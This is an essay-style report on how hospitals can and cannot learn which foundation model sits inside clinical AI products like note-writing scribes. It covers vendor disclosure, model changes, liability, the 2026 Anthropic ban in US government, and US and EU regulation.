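The vendor would most likely have sent its requests to another model. The scribe would have kept working, so the hospital would have had no outage to react to, but a different model would suddenly have been writing its notes. Quite possibly, the vendor would have switched again 19 days later, when the original model came back. Any test results the hospital held would not have covered the replacement model or, strictly speaking, the vendor's hurried adjustments to make it work.

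A hospital that didn't know which models its products were built on could still have planned for its scribe to stop working, since clinicians can type notes and hospitals keep procedures for when software fails. But on June 12 it couldn't have known which of its products, if any, the news affected. It would have had to ask every vendor, at the same time as the vendors' other customers.

A hospital that doesn't know which model its scribe vendor uses can't plan its backups sensibly. Some hospitals might keep a second scribe vendor in reserve. If both vendors build on the same model, a failure of that model stops both products, and the hospital discovers this only when it needs the backup.

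An up-to-date list would have been useful to a hospital on the first day. The hospital could have checked it that morning, asked the affected vendors which models they were switching to, and told clinicians to read their drafts more carefully for a while. The list wouldn't have given any advance warning, and only the vendor could have arranged a replacement model.

Models disappear in less dramatic ways too. In the first part of the intensive care study, a second model performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Verma and colleagues had to leave it out of the next part because it was no longer available.

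### Who answers for a harmful note

Liability gives hospitals another reason to care which model a product uses. On October 29, 2026, the AMA, the largest US physicians' group, published a framework for deciding who is responsible when clinical AI harms a patient, with separate responsibilities for physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the association's view that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when so much of its development and deployment is beyond their control. According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the framework also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that settle who covers the cost of a claim.

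In November the association went further and called for new federal and state laws. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the association wants to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The association thinks hospitals, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harmful errors that result when an organisation requires the use of a specific AI product.

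This is a lobbying position, not the law, and it comes from the group whose members would benefit. But hospitals should take it seriously, because if more of the responsibility moves to them, they will have to account for the tools they chose.

If a patient is harmed after a note records the wrong dose, her lawyer may ask whether Alder Valley had tested the software. The hospital could produce its test results from January. But if the vendor changed the model in March without telling anyone, those results are for a different product, and the hospital may first learn of the change during the lawsuit. It could reply that the vendor never told it. How much that would help depends on the contract and the court.

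Knowing which model a product uses can also weaken a hospital's legal position. A hospital that received notice of a model change and did nothing might look more careless than one that received none. This gives a cautious legal department some reason not to ask, even though the patient is better off if the hospital knows.

The AMA wants AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data, but a vendor could disclose both without naming the base model. Its advice to physicians is harder to reconcile with an unnamed model. AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* tells physicians to make sure they understand the tool they are using, and warns that AI-generated notes can put errors into the medical record. A physician at Alder Valley can learn how the scribe behaves, but can't find out much about the underlying model if the hospital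 doesn't know which one it is.

### "Test the product, not the model"

Many software buyers would reject the argument's conclusion. The finished note affects patients, and the model is only one of the things that shape it. The intensive care researchers improved accuracy in the first part of their study by rewriting the prompt, without changing the model. A hospital that tracked only the model's name would have missed those improvements, and would also miss a prompt change that made the notes worse. Testing the notes could catch both. On this view, the model's name is a distraction, because buyers who know it may be tempted to rely on general benchmarks when they could measure the quality of the notes.

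This is mostly right. If Alder Valley had to choose between a thorough test of the scribe and the name of its model, it should choose the test, because the name is a poor basis for deciding which scribe to buy.

The objection is weaker after the purchase. Test results apply to the product as it was on the day of the test, and the hospital has to know when they no longer hold. It could avoid the problem by checking a sample of notes every week, which would also pick up changes the vendor hadn't noticed. But weekly samples still miss rare errors, and checking them takes staff and somewhere to run the tests, which most of the health systems in the UPMC survey lacked.

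The objection does show that a notice naming only the model would be too narrow, because changes to the prompt, the settings or the router can matter just as much.

### "The name tells the hospital very little"

A second objection is that there isn't much to look up. Developers decide what to publish about their models, and the figures can be hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. In the early copies, the model's listed hallucination rate was 4.2%. By 5:20 that afternoon it was 2%, and the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance.

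Artificial Analysis put GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at 51% the same month. The two organisations were presumably measuring different things, but a hospital that looked up the model could have found hallucination rates of 2%, 4.2% and 51%. None of these figures is about visit notes. The 51% is also for the model at maximum effort, which a scribe vendor may be unwilling to pay for on every visit.

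So the objection holds for judging quality. Alder Valley can't tell from the model's name how good its notes will be, and a vendor that advertises a famous model hasn't shown much.

For other uses, the model's name only has to be correct and specific enough to match against somebody else's information. A hospital can compare notes with another hospital on the same model without the developer's help. It can also learn, without a benchmark, that the government has ordered the model's withdrawal or that the developer will retire it in January.

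The objection is strongest when a vendor has trained its own version of a model, because outsiders have probably never tested that version. A hospital could then use the base model's name for little more than guessing which weaknesses to look for.

### "It will be out of date in a month"

The last objection is that models may change faster than a hospital can review them. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* already labels it deprecated and suggests its successor. If a hospital committee meets once a quarter, it could approve a product built on one model and find at its next meeting that two newer versions have been released.

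Research is slower still, so a hospital that looks for published studies of its current model will usually find studies of an older one. The intensive care paper, for example, was submitted in September 2025 and appeared in July 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 5.

This is a good argument against asking once and filing the answer, but not against asking for notice of changes, because the faster models change, the sooner an old test result stops applying. It also slightly overstates the problem, because a vendor doesn't necessarily switch models when the developer releases a new one. If the vendor stays on one snapshot for six months, the model name it gives the hospital remains correct for that period.

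The objection does hold for the number of notices. A vendor that routes requests among several models, and updates each one as soon as it can, might send a notice every couple of weeks. A large health system could assign someone to read them and decide which ones require a new test. Nobody at Birch Lane, a small clinic, has time for that, so the clinic would probably be better off with a vendor that rarely changes models than with one that announces every change promptly.

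## Why buyers often cannot tell which model they have

Alder Valley's scribe vendor knows which model it requests, because its software sends the model's name with every transcript. That name may not reach the hospital, for several reasons. Privacy agreements leave out companies that never handle patient data, and each company in the chain has contracts only with the companies it deals with directly. Vendors add AI features to software the hospital already has, and a single screen sometimes uses several models. Vendors also have commercial reasons to say little, and asking the product which model it uses doesn't produce a reliable answer.

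### Privacy agreements follow the data

Alder Valley's privacy paperwork doesn't mention the model developer, because the developer never receives patient data. With other products, the model developer may receive patient data, depending on how the cloud platform runs the model.

On Amazon Bedrock, part of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), a model's developer normally receives no data from customers' use of the model. AWS's *Data protection* explains that after the developer delivers its model, AWS copies the software into an account run by AWS staff. The developer can't get into that account, so it can't see the logs, the customers' requests or the model's replies.

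According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer who wanted to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in June 2026 had to let AWS share its requests and the model's replies with Anthropic, and let them be stored for up to 30 days. Bedrock blocked requests to these two models from customers who hadn't agreed. Most other models had no such condition. If Fable's safeguards declined a request and Opus 4.8 answered it instead, Opus's reply didn't go to Anthropic. So Anthropic might have received the finished note from one patient visit but not from the next. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* objected that regulated companies had chosen Bedrock because developers never saw their data.

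The condition may not have lasted. In August, AWS was telling customers that inputs and outputs were "never shared with model providers". In November, under the terms for its separate European cloud, AWS itself stored all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and did not pass it on, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS may have changed its policy, but the European terms may just differ from the American ones, and the August wording may be loose marketing.

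While the condition applied, a vendor that wrote visit notes with Fable 5 through Bedrock would have sent patient data to Anthropic, and somebody in the chain would presumably have needed an agreement with the company. If the vendor had used Opus 4.8 instead, Anthropic wouldn't have received the data, so presumably nobody would have needed that agreement. A hospital whose privacy paperwork names no model developer therefore can't conclude much about whose model it has.

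### Each contract covers one link

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system, has published one complete chain of suppliers. Its 2025 list of AI uses includes a cybersecurity tool from Andesite AI, which used Claude Sonnet through Amazon Bedrock, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The VA deals with Andesite, which deals with Amazon, which deals with Anthropic. The VA most likely learned about Claude from Andesite. FedScoop's account of the entry gives the model's tier, Sonnet, but not its version.

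Other agencies' lists can be vaguer. FedScoop warns that agencies may have left out the model or its maker, or listed a use of Claude under a cloud company's name.

A hospital can easily end up with a useless answer in the same way, even if nobody lies to it. The engineers at Alder Valley's vendor know the exact model ID, but the salesperson who answers the hospital's questions may know only "Claude". If the hospital had bought the scribe through another company, that company might know only the scribe's brand name.

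Merritt Baer, chief security officer of the AI security company Enkrypt AI, told VentureBeat that companies believe they have approved an AI vendor when they have really approved "an interface, not the underlying system". VentureBeat also cites a January 2026 survey of 200 American heads of information security, in which 15% said they had full visibility into their software supply chains, up from 3% a year earlier. Panorays, which ran the survey, sells software for managing supplier risk, so it benefits from low figures. But respondents were judging their own work, and some of the 15% may be too confident.

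### AI that arrives in an update

A hospital's purchasing staff examine a product before the hospital signs a contract, but AI features increasingly arrive later, in software the hospital has used for years. Epic (2025) tells customers in a feature list that AI "is built into Epic and already in use" and that the company frequently adds more. McGunigal (2025), in *Healthcare Intelligence*, a set of slides on Epic's AI, counted 374 Epic customers using generative AI and more than 120 uses live or in development. A few months later, Epic's chief executive told customers that the company was working on more than 160 AI projects, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic unveils AI solutions for clinicians, patients and RCM*. By February 2026, 85% of Epic's customers were using its generative AI features, an Epic spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare. A committee that reviews only new suppliers might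 have reviewed none of these features, because Epic was already a supplier.

Some buyers do check their AI tools. Physicians at UC San Diego Health tried Epic's chart-summarising tool before the health system deployed it. Epic also charges for its AI, either by use or as a suite, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI shift*, so a buyer's finance department would presumably notice the charges.

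Smaller products are easier to miss. Baer argues in VentureBeat that security teams learned to find unapproved online services because each one left traces, such as a new login or a new store of data. Suppose Alder Valley's appointment software starts using a language model to sort patients' messages. Staff would log in as before, and the vendor's servers would send the requests to the model, so nothing new would appear in the hospital's own network records.

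### Several models behind one screen

A record system can summarise charts with one model and draft replies to patients with another, so a correct answer about one feature may be wrong for the next. The screen usually doesn't show which model is in use. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* names the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok in its methods section, but not the one behind Microsoft's Copilot, because Copilot didn't display it.

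A vendor may also choose to build a product on several models. The US State Department's internal chatbot uses several, and a person familiar with it told FedScoop that this proved to be the right approach when the department had to remove one.

### Why vendors say little

A vendor's best reason not to name its model is that it may want to switch to another. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him arguing that relying on a single model had been a mistake. A vendor that names a model in its contracts has to renegotiate them to switch to a better model, and a model named in its advertising soon looks old.

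Customers sometimes want the vendor to be free to switch models. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a managing director at FTI Technology, which serves legal clients, told Bloomberg Government that the company would switch to an OpenAI model if a client was "spooked" (*Anthropic's Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge*). Vendors also take a risk by naming their model, because they may then have to answer for a political dispute they have no part in.

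Vendors can also argue that the choice of model is a trade secret. They may have spent months finding out which model writes the best cardiology note, and a competitor could use the result without doing the same testing. This argument is plausible for details such as which model handles which step and when a router picks the expensive one. It's weaker for the base model's name alone, because a competitor can test the handful of leading models itself. Some vendors also disclose the name when it helps sales, as Abridge did with GPT-5.5.

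Vendors also have a financial reason not to name the model, which is to protect their margins. Developers publish their prices, so a buyer who knows the model can estimate what each note costs the vendor. Suppose a visit needs 5,000 tokens of input and produces an 800-token note. At Anthropic's September prices, that comes to 3.6 cents with Opus 5.5 and 0.9 cents with Haiku 4.5, not counting any extra reasoning. A hospital with these figures might ask why its subscription costs so much more. The vendor could fairly reply that most of its costs come from speech recognition, integration, support and testing, but it would rather avoid the question, especially if it has switched from Opus to Haiku without telling its customers.

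These are decent reasons to keep the model's name off a public website, but they don't justify much secrecy towards a customer who has agreed to keep it confidential. A vendor can remain free to switch models and still tell its customers each time it does.

### Asking the product

Alder Valley's clinicians can't ask the scribe which model it is built on, because it has no chat window. For products that have one, the obvious test is to type the question.

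A language model has no built-in way to look up its own model ID. It answers from patterns in its training text and from the vendor's instructions, so if those instructions call it "Alder Assistant, a proprietary clinical model", it will probably repeat that. Even without instructions, it can be wrong. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer.

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) distinguishes several forms of this confusion. A model may misstate its maker, version or purpose, or present a link to another company's service as its own. The paper attributes the mistaken links to training on general text, which often mentions popular services. A model trained on enough text about ChatGPT can learn to respond as though it were ChatGPT.

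When a buyer asks a chatbot "who made you?", the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, but the buyer can't tell which it is. Even a right answer names only the developer, not the model's family, tier or snapshot. *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*, a study of advice about sedation, nonetheless tried to establish the versions behind three chatbots partly by asking the chatbots themselves. It also used the products' own descriptions and public documentation, which are better evidence.

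### What an outsider can learn about Epic

Epic is a good test of how far public information goes, because so many people have written about its software. A June 2026 copy of the company's public AI page, *Artificial Intelligence*, names one outside model, in a video caption about using "state-of-the-art language models, like GPT-4". Epic's undated post *Cool Stuff Now* has the same sentence. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so Epic had probably not updated the caption by June 2026. The word "like" also means that the sentence would still be true if Epic had stopped using GPT-4.

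Published research identifies models more exactly, but it describes products as they were when studied. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* found seven studies of AI-drafted replies to patients in working record systems, and all seven tested Epic with GPT-4. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's chart summary tool at UC San Diego used the original March 2023 version of GPT-4.

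Ten physicians there tested the tool in August and September 2024, when that version was about 17 months old. It could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, including its own output. The physicians commented on 147 summaries, and the reviewers counted 27 complaints about technical limits such as this one. One physician got a summary of only two notes because the tool had no room for more. The version mattered a great deal in practice, and the hospital's researchers knew which one they had tested. The study, published in January 2026, mentions GPT-5.1, which can take in 400,000 tokens, but doesn't establish which model Epic's tool was using by then.

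There is less evidence about AI Charting, Epic's scribe. Epic says it uses various models through Microsoft Azure. Microsoft had earlier described Epic features that build on its Azure OpenAI Service, but its platform also offers Claude models, so the use of Azure doesn't identify the developer.

It isn't clear from outside how much of the scribe is Epic's own work. Microsoft's earlier announcement also mentioned Nuance DAX Express, a version of Microsoft's note-drafting product. Michael Han, chief medical information officer of MultiCare Health System, an Epic customer, was at the Epic conference where the scribe was unveiled. He told Becker's Hospital Review that it appeared to be "more of a white labeling of an existing tool", meaning another company's product under Epic's name. Han was guessing, and he may have been wrong about the final product, which came out months later.

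Epic has its own model, Curiosity, which Fierce Healthcare describes as a medical foundation model. In Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*, Hain says that Epic is building "medical event models" and training them on health records instead of general web text. Epic's page links Curiosity to predicting patients' health. None of this suggests that Curiosity writes visit notes, so readers shouldn't assume that it does.

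In the same interview, Hain says that Epic's employees use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that more than half of that use is by people who aren't developers. He is describing how Epic's staff work, and he doesn't say that Claude processes patient records in Epic's products. Epic could therefore truthfully tell a hospital that it uses Claude even if none of its products did.

Epic's customers may know much more than the public does. The company keeps its detailed AI guides behind a customer login and tells readers of its 2025 feature list to share the information only within their organisation. Public sources therefore can't establish that Epic refuses to tell hospitals which models they are using, but anyone without a login, including a patient, an independent researcher or a hospital still choosing a record system, can't find out.

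### What veterinary AI vendors publish

*A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (Brundage, 2026) covers a whole market rather than a single company like Epic, though that market is animal care. In November 2025, Brundage found 71 clinical AI products on sale to vets in North America. Scribes and other tools that generate or process text made up 47 of them, 19 read medical images, and 5 did something more specialised. He saved a copy of each vendor's website and checked it for 25 items, such as the source of the training data, accuracy figures and known ways the product fails.

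The average score was 6.4%, and he found none of the items for 45 of the 71 products. Text tools did worst. Only one of the 47 cited peer-reviewed evidence or gave proper accuracy figures, compared with 7 of the 19 imaging products. When he gave safety items more weight, imaging products averaged 13.1% and text tools 1.8%.

Brundage gave no credit for a claim of "98% accuracy" unless the vendor added supporting detail, such as the sample size. He scored the products alone, but got nearly the same results when he rescored 14 of them a week later. He counted only what a buyer could read without contacting the vendor, and some vendors may tell customers more in private, as Epic does.

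The audit doesn't measure whether vendors name their base models, because none of its 25 items covers that. The closest item gives credit for stating the type of model, and "a large language model" would presumably have been enough. Vendors that publish almost nothing about their products are unlikely to name a supplier, but that is an inference. Results for hospital products could well be better, because some AI for human patients needs federal approval before sale in the United States, while veterinary AI does not.

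### The search for Claude in government software

In 2026, the US government had to find out where it was using Anthropic's models. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms to keep Claude out of mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon rejected them. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products within six months.

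Two days earlier, the Pentagon had told two major defence contractors to assess how much they relied on Claude, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Existing records were of limited use. FedScoop reviewed 20 agencies' 2025 lists of AI uses and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which it called almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's list didn't mention Claude, although roughly 100 of the department's engineers were using Anthropic's products to write code.

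Direct use was fairly easy to stop. The Treasury said its engineers moved to other tools without difficulty. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) notes that staff at HHS, the health department, had been able to query Claude directly. The department quickly switched this off. Software that depended on Claude needed more planning. HHS told the heads of IT in its divisions to start preparing for its possible loss while they waited for formal guidance, beginning with "understanding dependencies". A hospital with no list of its models would also have to start by finding out which of its software depends on which model.

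Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) points out that software companies often subcontract to or partner with each other, so the people using an application may not realise that it relies on Anthropic. A Pentagon memo of March 6 gave the military and its contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from defence work, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A nearly identical memo of April 2 moved the deadline to September 29. The Air Force didn't issue its own order until May 21. On July 9, its research laboratory wrote to contractors asking them to find every use of Anthropic's products, report back by August 1 and remove them by September 1, according to memos that Breaking Defense obtained.

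Contractors also weren't sure which uses of Claude the ban covered. Some had used Claude to write or test code for a product that didn't contain it, and Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban’s fallout* (2026) reports that they couldn't find official guidance on whether this counted. The law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* warned that they might even have to disclose using Claude to prepare proposals. Labrynth, which makes software for permits and compliance, had a simpler problem because it knew its products were built on Claude. It moved the ones it sells to customers to Google's Gemini.

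By September 10, about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models, Michael told reporters. The work in Maven, a data analysis system run by the contractor Palantir, had moved months before. On October 5, just over seven months after the ban and more than five weeks past the original deadline, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Prensa Libre also ran the story, as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report on the BBC's story, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

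Seven months is too long an estimate for the search alone, because the Pentagon also had to choose replacements and move the work. At first, Claude was the only model on its classified systems. A judge temporarily blocked the ban in late March, and an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting only on September 25, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Some contractors may reasonably have waited for the courts to decide.

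A hospital has far fewer systems to search than the Pentagon, but much less power over its suppliers. The Pentagon could threaten a contractor with the loss of its defence work. Even so, the Air Force laboratory had contractors fill in an online form, which depended on their knowing what was inside software they had bought from somebody else.

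## What the law makes vendors disclose

No major American rule makes Alder Valley's vendor tell the hospital which base model its scribe runs on, which version it is, or when either changes. Many rules require disclosures about AI, but these tend to go to a regulator, the public or the patient, or to describe the finished product without identifying the model inside. Under European law, more of this information reaches the vendor, but it usually doesn't reach the hospital.

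For ordinary American hospitals, the rule that came closest covered electronic health records. Its AI requirements end on December 28, 2026.

### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification programme for record systems. Software companies can choose whether to join, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to HHS figures in Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

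ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), usually called HTI-1, added requirements for AI to this programme. They applied to "predictive decision support interventions", meaning technology that supports decisions by using relationships learned from training data to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A typical example is an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that companies didn't have to include such tools in their certified software. Those that did had to describe each tool under 31 headings called *source attributes*.

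The attributes include who developed and funded the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, how the developer selected the training data, whether it uses race or sex as an input, who tested it externally, and how accurate it was. A hospital committee choosing between two sepsis alerts would want most of this information.

None of the 31 entries is for the base model. The closest is the entry for the name and contact details of the tool's developer. If a record-system company built a chart summariser on GPT-4, it could presumably enter its own name there, because it developed the summariser. The list suits a sepsis score that one company trained and sold, but it works less well for a product built on another company's model, because the company filling in the training data entry may never have seen the training data.

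HTI-1's list for predictive tools also omitted the version. Release and revision dates appeared only on a separate, shorter list for tools based on published evidence, such as a vaccination reminder taken from a clinical guideline. A hospital therefore had no right under HTI-1 to know when the model behind a risk score was last replaced.

Two attributes concerned changes to the tool. The company had to describe how and how often it updated the tool, and how often it corrected the tool's performance after finding a problem. "We update the model quarterly" would be a reasonable entry for the first, but it wouldn't notify a buyer when a particular change was made. These two were among 11 attributes that the company could mark as unavailable.

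From January 1, 2025, companies had to review the attributes and update them as necessary. These updates could have revealed a model change indirectly. If a company replaced the model and retested the tool, its accuracy figures should have changed, and a hospital that kept checking the entries might have asked why. But new figures could also have come from a new prompt or a larger test.

The rule also let hospitals add their own attributes. Alder Valley could have added one called "base model", but it would still have had to get the answer from the vendor.

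### Which products HTI-1 covered

The definition was broad. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that it didn't depend on a tool's level of risk or intended use. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet Decision Support Interventions* (2024) lists two exclusions: simulations whose settings come from the modeller rather than from training data, and unsupervised machine learning that doesn't predict an unknown value. Neither appears to exempt language models in general. When ONC later proposed to repeal the attributes, it referred to transparency for "a predictive or generative AI application", so it evidently thought the definition covered at least some generative tools.

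Scribes are harder to classify. A chart summary that a clinician reads before choosing a treatment supports a decision fairly directly, while a visit note mostly records decisions the clinician has already made. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, an online guide, interprets the definition as excluding "workflow tools" that don't make patient-specific clinical recommendations, but the definition itself has no such exception. A scribe that also suggests orders or diagnoses would be closer to the kind of tool the rule was about.

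The definition doesn't matter for Alder Valley, because the hospital bought its scribe from another company, and the duty to supply the information applied only to tools that the record-system company supplied as part of its certified software. The record system had to provide somewhere to enter attributes for other companies' predictive tools, but HTI-1 didn't require those companies to fill them in. So if scribes counted at all, Epic might have had to describe its own scribe, but a rival whose scribe ran inside the same record system would not have had to.

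### The repeal

ONC published its final repeal rule, known as HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. The rule takes effect on December 28, apart from a few provisions that follow on January 1, 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives December 28 as the date for the AI provisions. The old duties therefore still apply in early December, though a company has little reason to put much work into them now.

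According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), HTI-5 removes the attributes for predictive tools and the duty to keep those attributes up to date. The rule also ends a related HTI-1 duty to manage the tools' risks, which required companies to analyse each tool for problems such as unreliability, unfairness and poor security, take steps to reduce them, and publish a summary of how they did this.

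ONC had set out its reasons in its December 2025 proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ASTP/ONC, 2025). Nobody seemed to use the attributes. ONC had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one, and developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background. It also had no public evidence that the attributes had improved care. In 2024 it had estimated that the policy could save up to $3 billion over ten years by getting hospitals to choose better sepsis tools, but it now concluded that the expected benefits weren't appearing.

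ONC also agreed with the developers that the rule was inconsistent, because it applied to makers of certified record systems but not to the many other companies selling similar AI. The agency wanted to remove what it saw as a barrier to innovation, in line with a January 2025 presidential order.

ONC is probably right that few people looked at the attributes, since I would expect a heavily used feature to have left some public trace. But the evidence about usage is weaker than it sounds. If an administrator at Alder Valley had read an attribute, the evidence would most likely be in the hospital's or the record-system company's logs, which the public can't see. The attributes had also been available for less than a year, and ONC's source for clinicians' lack of time was a letter from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to do the work.

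The complaint about inconsistency is accurate, as Alder Valley's scribe shows, but unequal coverage could be a reason to extend a rule as well as to repeal it. ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal authority to treat similar technologies alike.

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some argued that ONC had the wrong readers in mind, because the attributes were for a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. HTI-1's wording supports their argument, since it required access for "a limited set of identified users", which sounds more like a committee than every nurse on a ward. A purchasing team might get most of the value of the attributes by reading them once, before signing a contract.

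ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but still removed the AI attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic, the final rule's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The estimated $1.55 billion in savings is for all of HTI-5, not just the removal of the AI attributes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that HTI-5 cuts 14 of the programme's 60 requirements and revises seven more.

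ONC kept all 13 privacy and security requirements, which it had also proposed to drop, after healthcare providers objected, according to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter that favours the rule. Small and rural providers were the most worried, because they doubted that they could negotiate for such features themselves. The same reasoning applies to information about AI, since a clinic like Birch Lane that can't negotiate for an audit log probably can't get a vendor to name its model.

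The nondiscrimination rule is a poor substitute for the attributes, because it puts the duty on the hospital rather than the vendor. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, hospitals that receive federal funds must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, sex, age and similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. Vendors used to have to supply some of this information through the attributes, but they no longer have to.

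HTI-1 never entitled hospitals to the base model's name, so a hospital that wants only the name loses nothing from the repeal. The repeal does remove a standard form that companies had to keep current, and a later rule could have added a line for the model to that form.

### Medical devices

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device, and much hospital AI doesn't. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes from that category administrative software, many record-keeping functions, and some decision support that lets clinicians review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying on it. A scribe that only drafts notes will usually fall outside the FDA's rules, but one that analyses the recording for signs of depression may well be covered. Legal status depends heavily on what the vendor claims the product is for, so two scribes built on the same model can be treated differently.

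If Alder Valley's scribe were a device, the hospital would get labelling that covers its intended use, instructions and warnings. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance recommending that labels for AI devices also describe the inputs, the outputs and how well the model performs. It suggested a model card, a short standard summary, as one way to do this. A vendor could follow all of this advice without mentioning that another company trained the model.

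Under section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the maker of a device that can connect to the internet must give the FDA a *software bill of materials*, a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software in the product. The FDA recommends that makers share the list with users too. But a model that runs on a cloud platform isn't installed in the device, so the list might show only the code that sends requests to the platform. A hospital engineer could perhaps guess the platform from that code, but not the model or the snapshot.

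The FDA also lets a device maker describe in advance which changes it intends to make and how it will test them, in a *predetermined change control plan*. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. The agency's guidance recommends telling users about the updates, which is the nearest thing in American device law to a notice of model changes. But a plan can only cover changes specific enough to describe beforehand, such as retraining a model on newer scans. A switch to a language model that another company hasn't released yet would be hard to include.

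If a device maker rents its model, the FDA may ask questions that only the model's developer can answer. One proposed solution is a *master file*, which suppliers of materials and components already use. The supplier sends confidential details directly to the FDA and permits particular device makers to refer to them. The FDA reads the file when it reviews the device, and the device maker may never see its contents.

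For a foundation model, this would let a developer describe its training data and tests to the regulator without giving them to every small vendor that rents the model. That would probably improve the FDA's reviews, but it would help the hospital only if the FDA also published which model and version each file describes and which devices refer to it. The public record could be limited to those details, which don't seem especially sensitive. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that federal health officials are weighing regulations for generative AI devices, and that legal experts have doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

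The FDA's public list of AI devices could carry some of this information. In 2025, the agency said it would explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models. A tag would show hospitals that a device contains such a model, but not who made it.

### Privacy law

HIPAA binds the scribe vendor's subcontractors, but it gives the hospital no general right to see a list of them. HHS can inspect the vendor's records, so it could find out which cloud company receives Alder Valley's transcripts even if the vendor wouldn't tell the hospital.

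European privacy law is stricter. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that processes personal data for a customer can't bring in another processor without the customer's written authorisation. The customer may authorise each processor individually or give general permission, in which case the company must announce any addition or replacement in advance so that the customer can object. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU.

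If Alder Valley were in France or the UK, it would therefore be entitled to know about the cloud company, but it might not learn who developed the model. A vendor has to disclose Anthropic if it sends transcripts there directly. If it uses Claude through a cloud platform, where Anthropic receives no data, it may only have to disclose the platform.

The same limit applies to changes. A vendor that moved its requests from Anthropic to OpenAI would have to announce a new processor. Article 28 wouldn't require notice of a move from Opus to Haiku on the same platform, because the same companies would receive the same data, even though that move could easily affect the notes more.

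### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models, to prepare documentation for companies that intend to build the models into their own products, and to keep it up to date. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, its release date, its architecture and number of parameters, the kinds of input and output it handles, its licence, and information about the training data. The documentation has to give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, though developers may protect their trade secrets.

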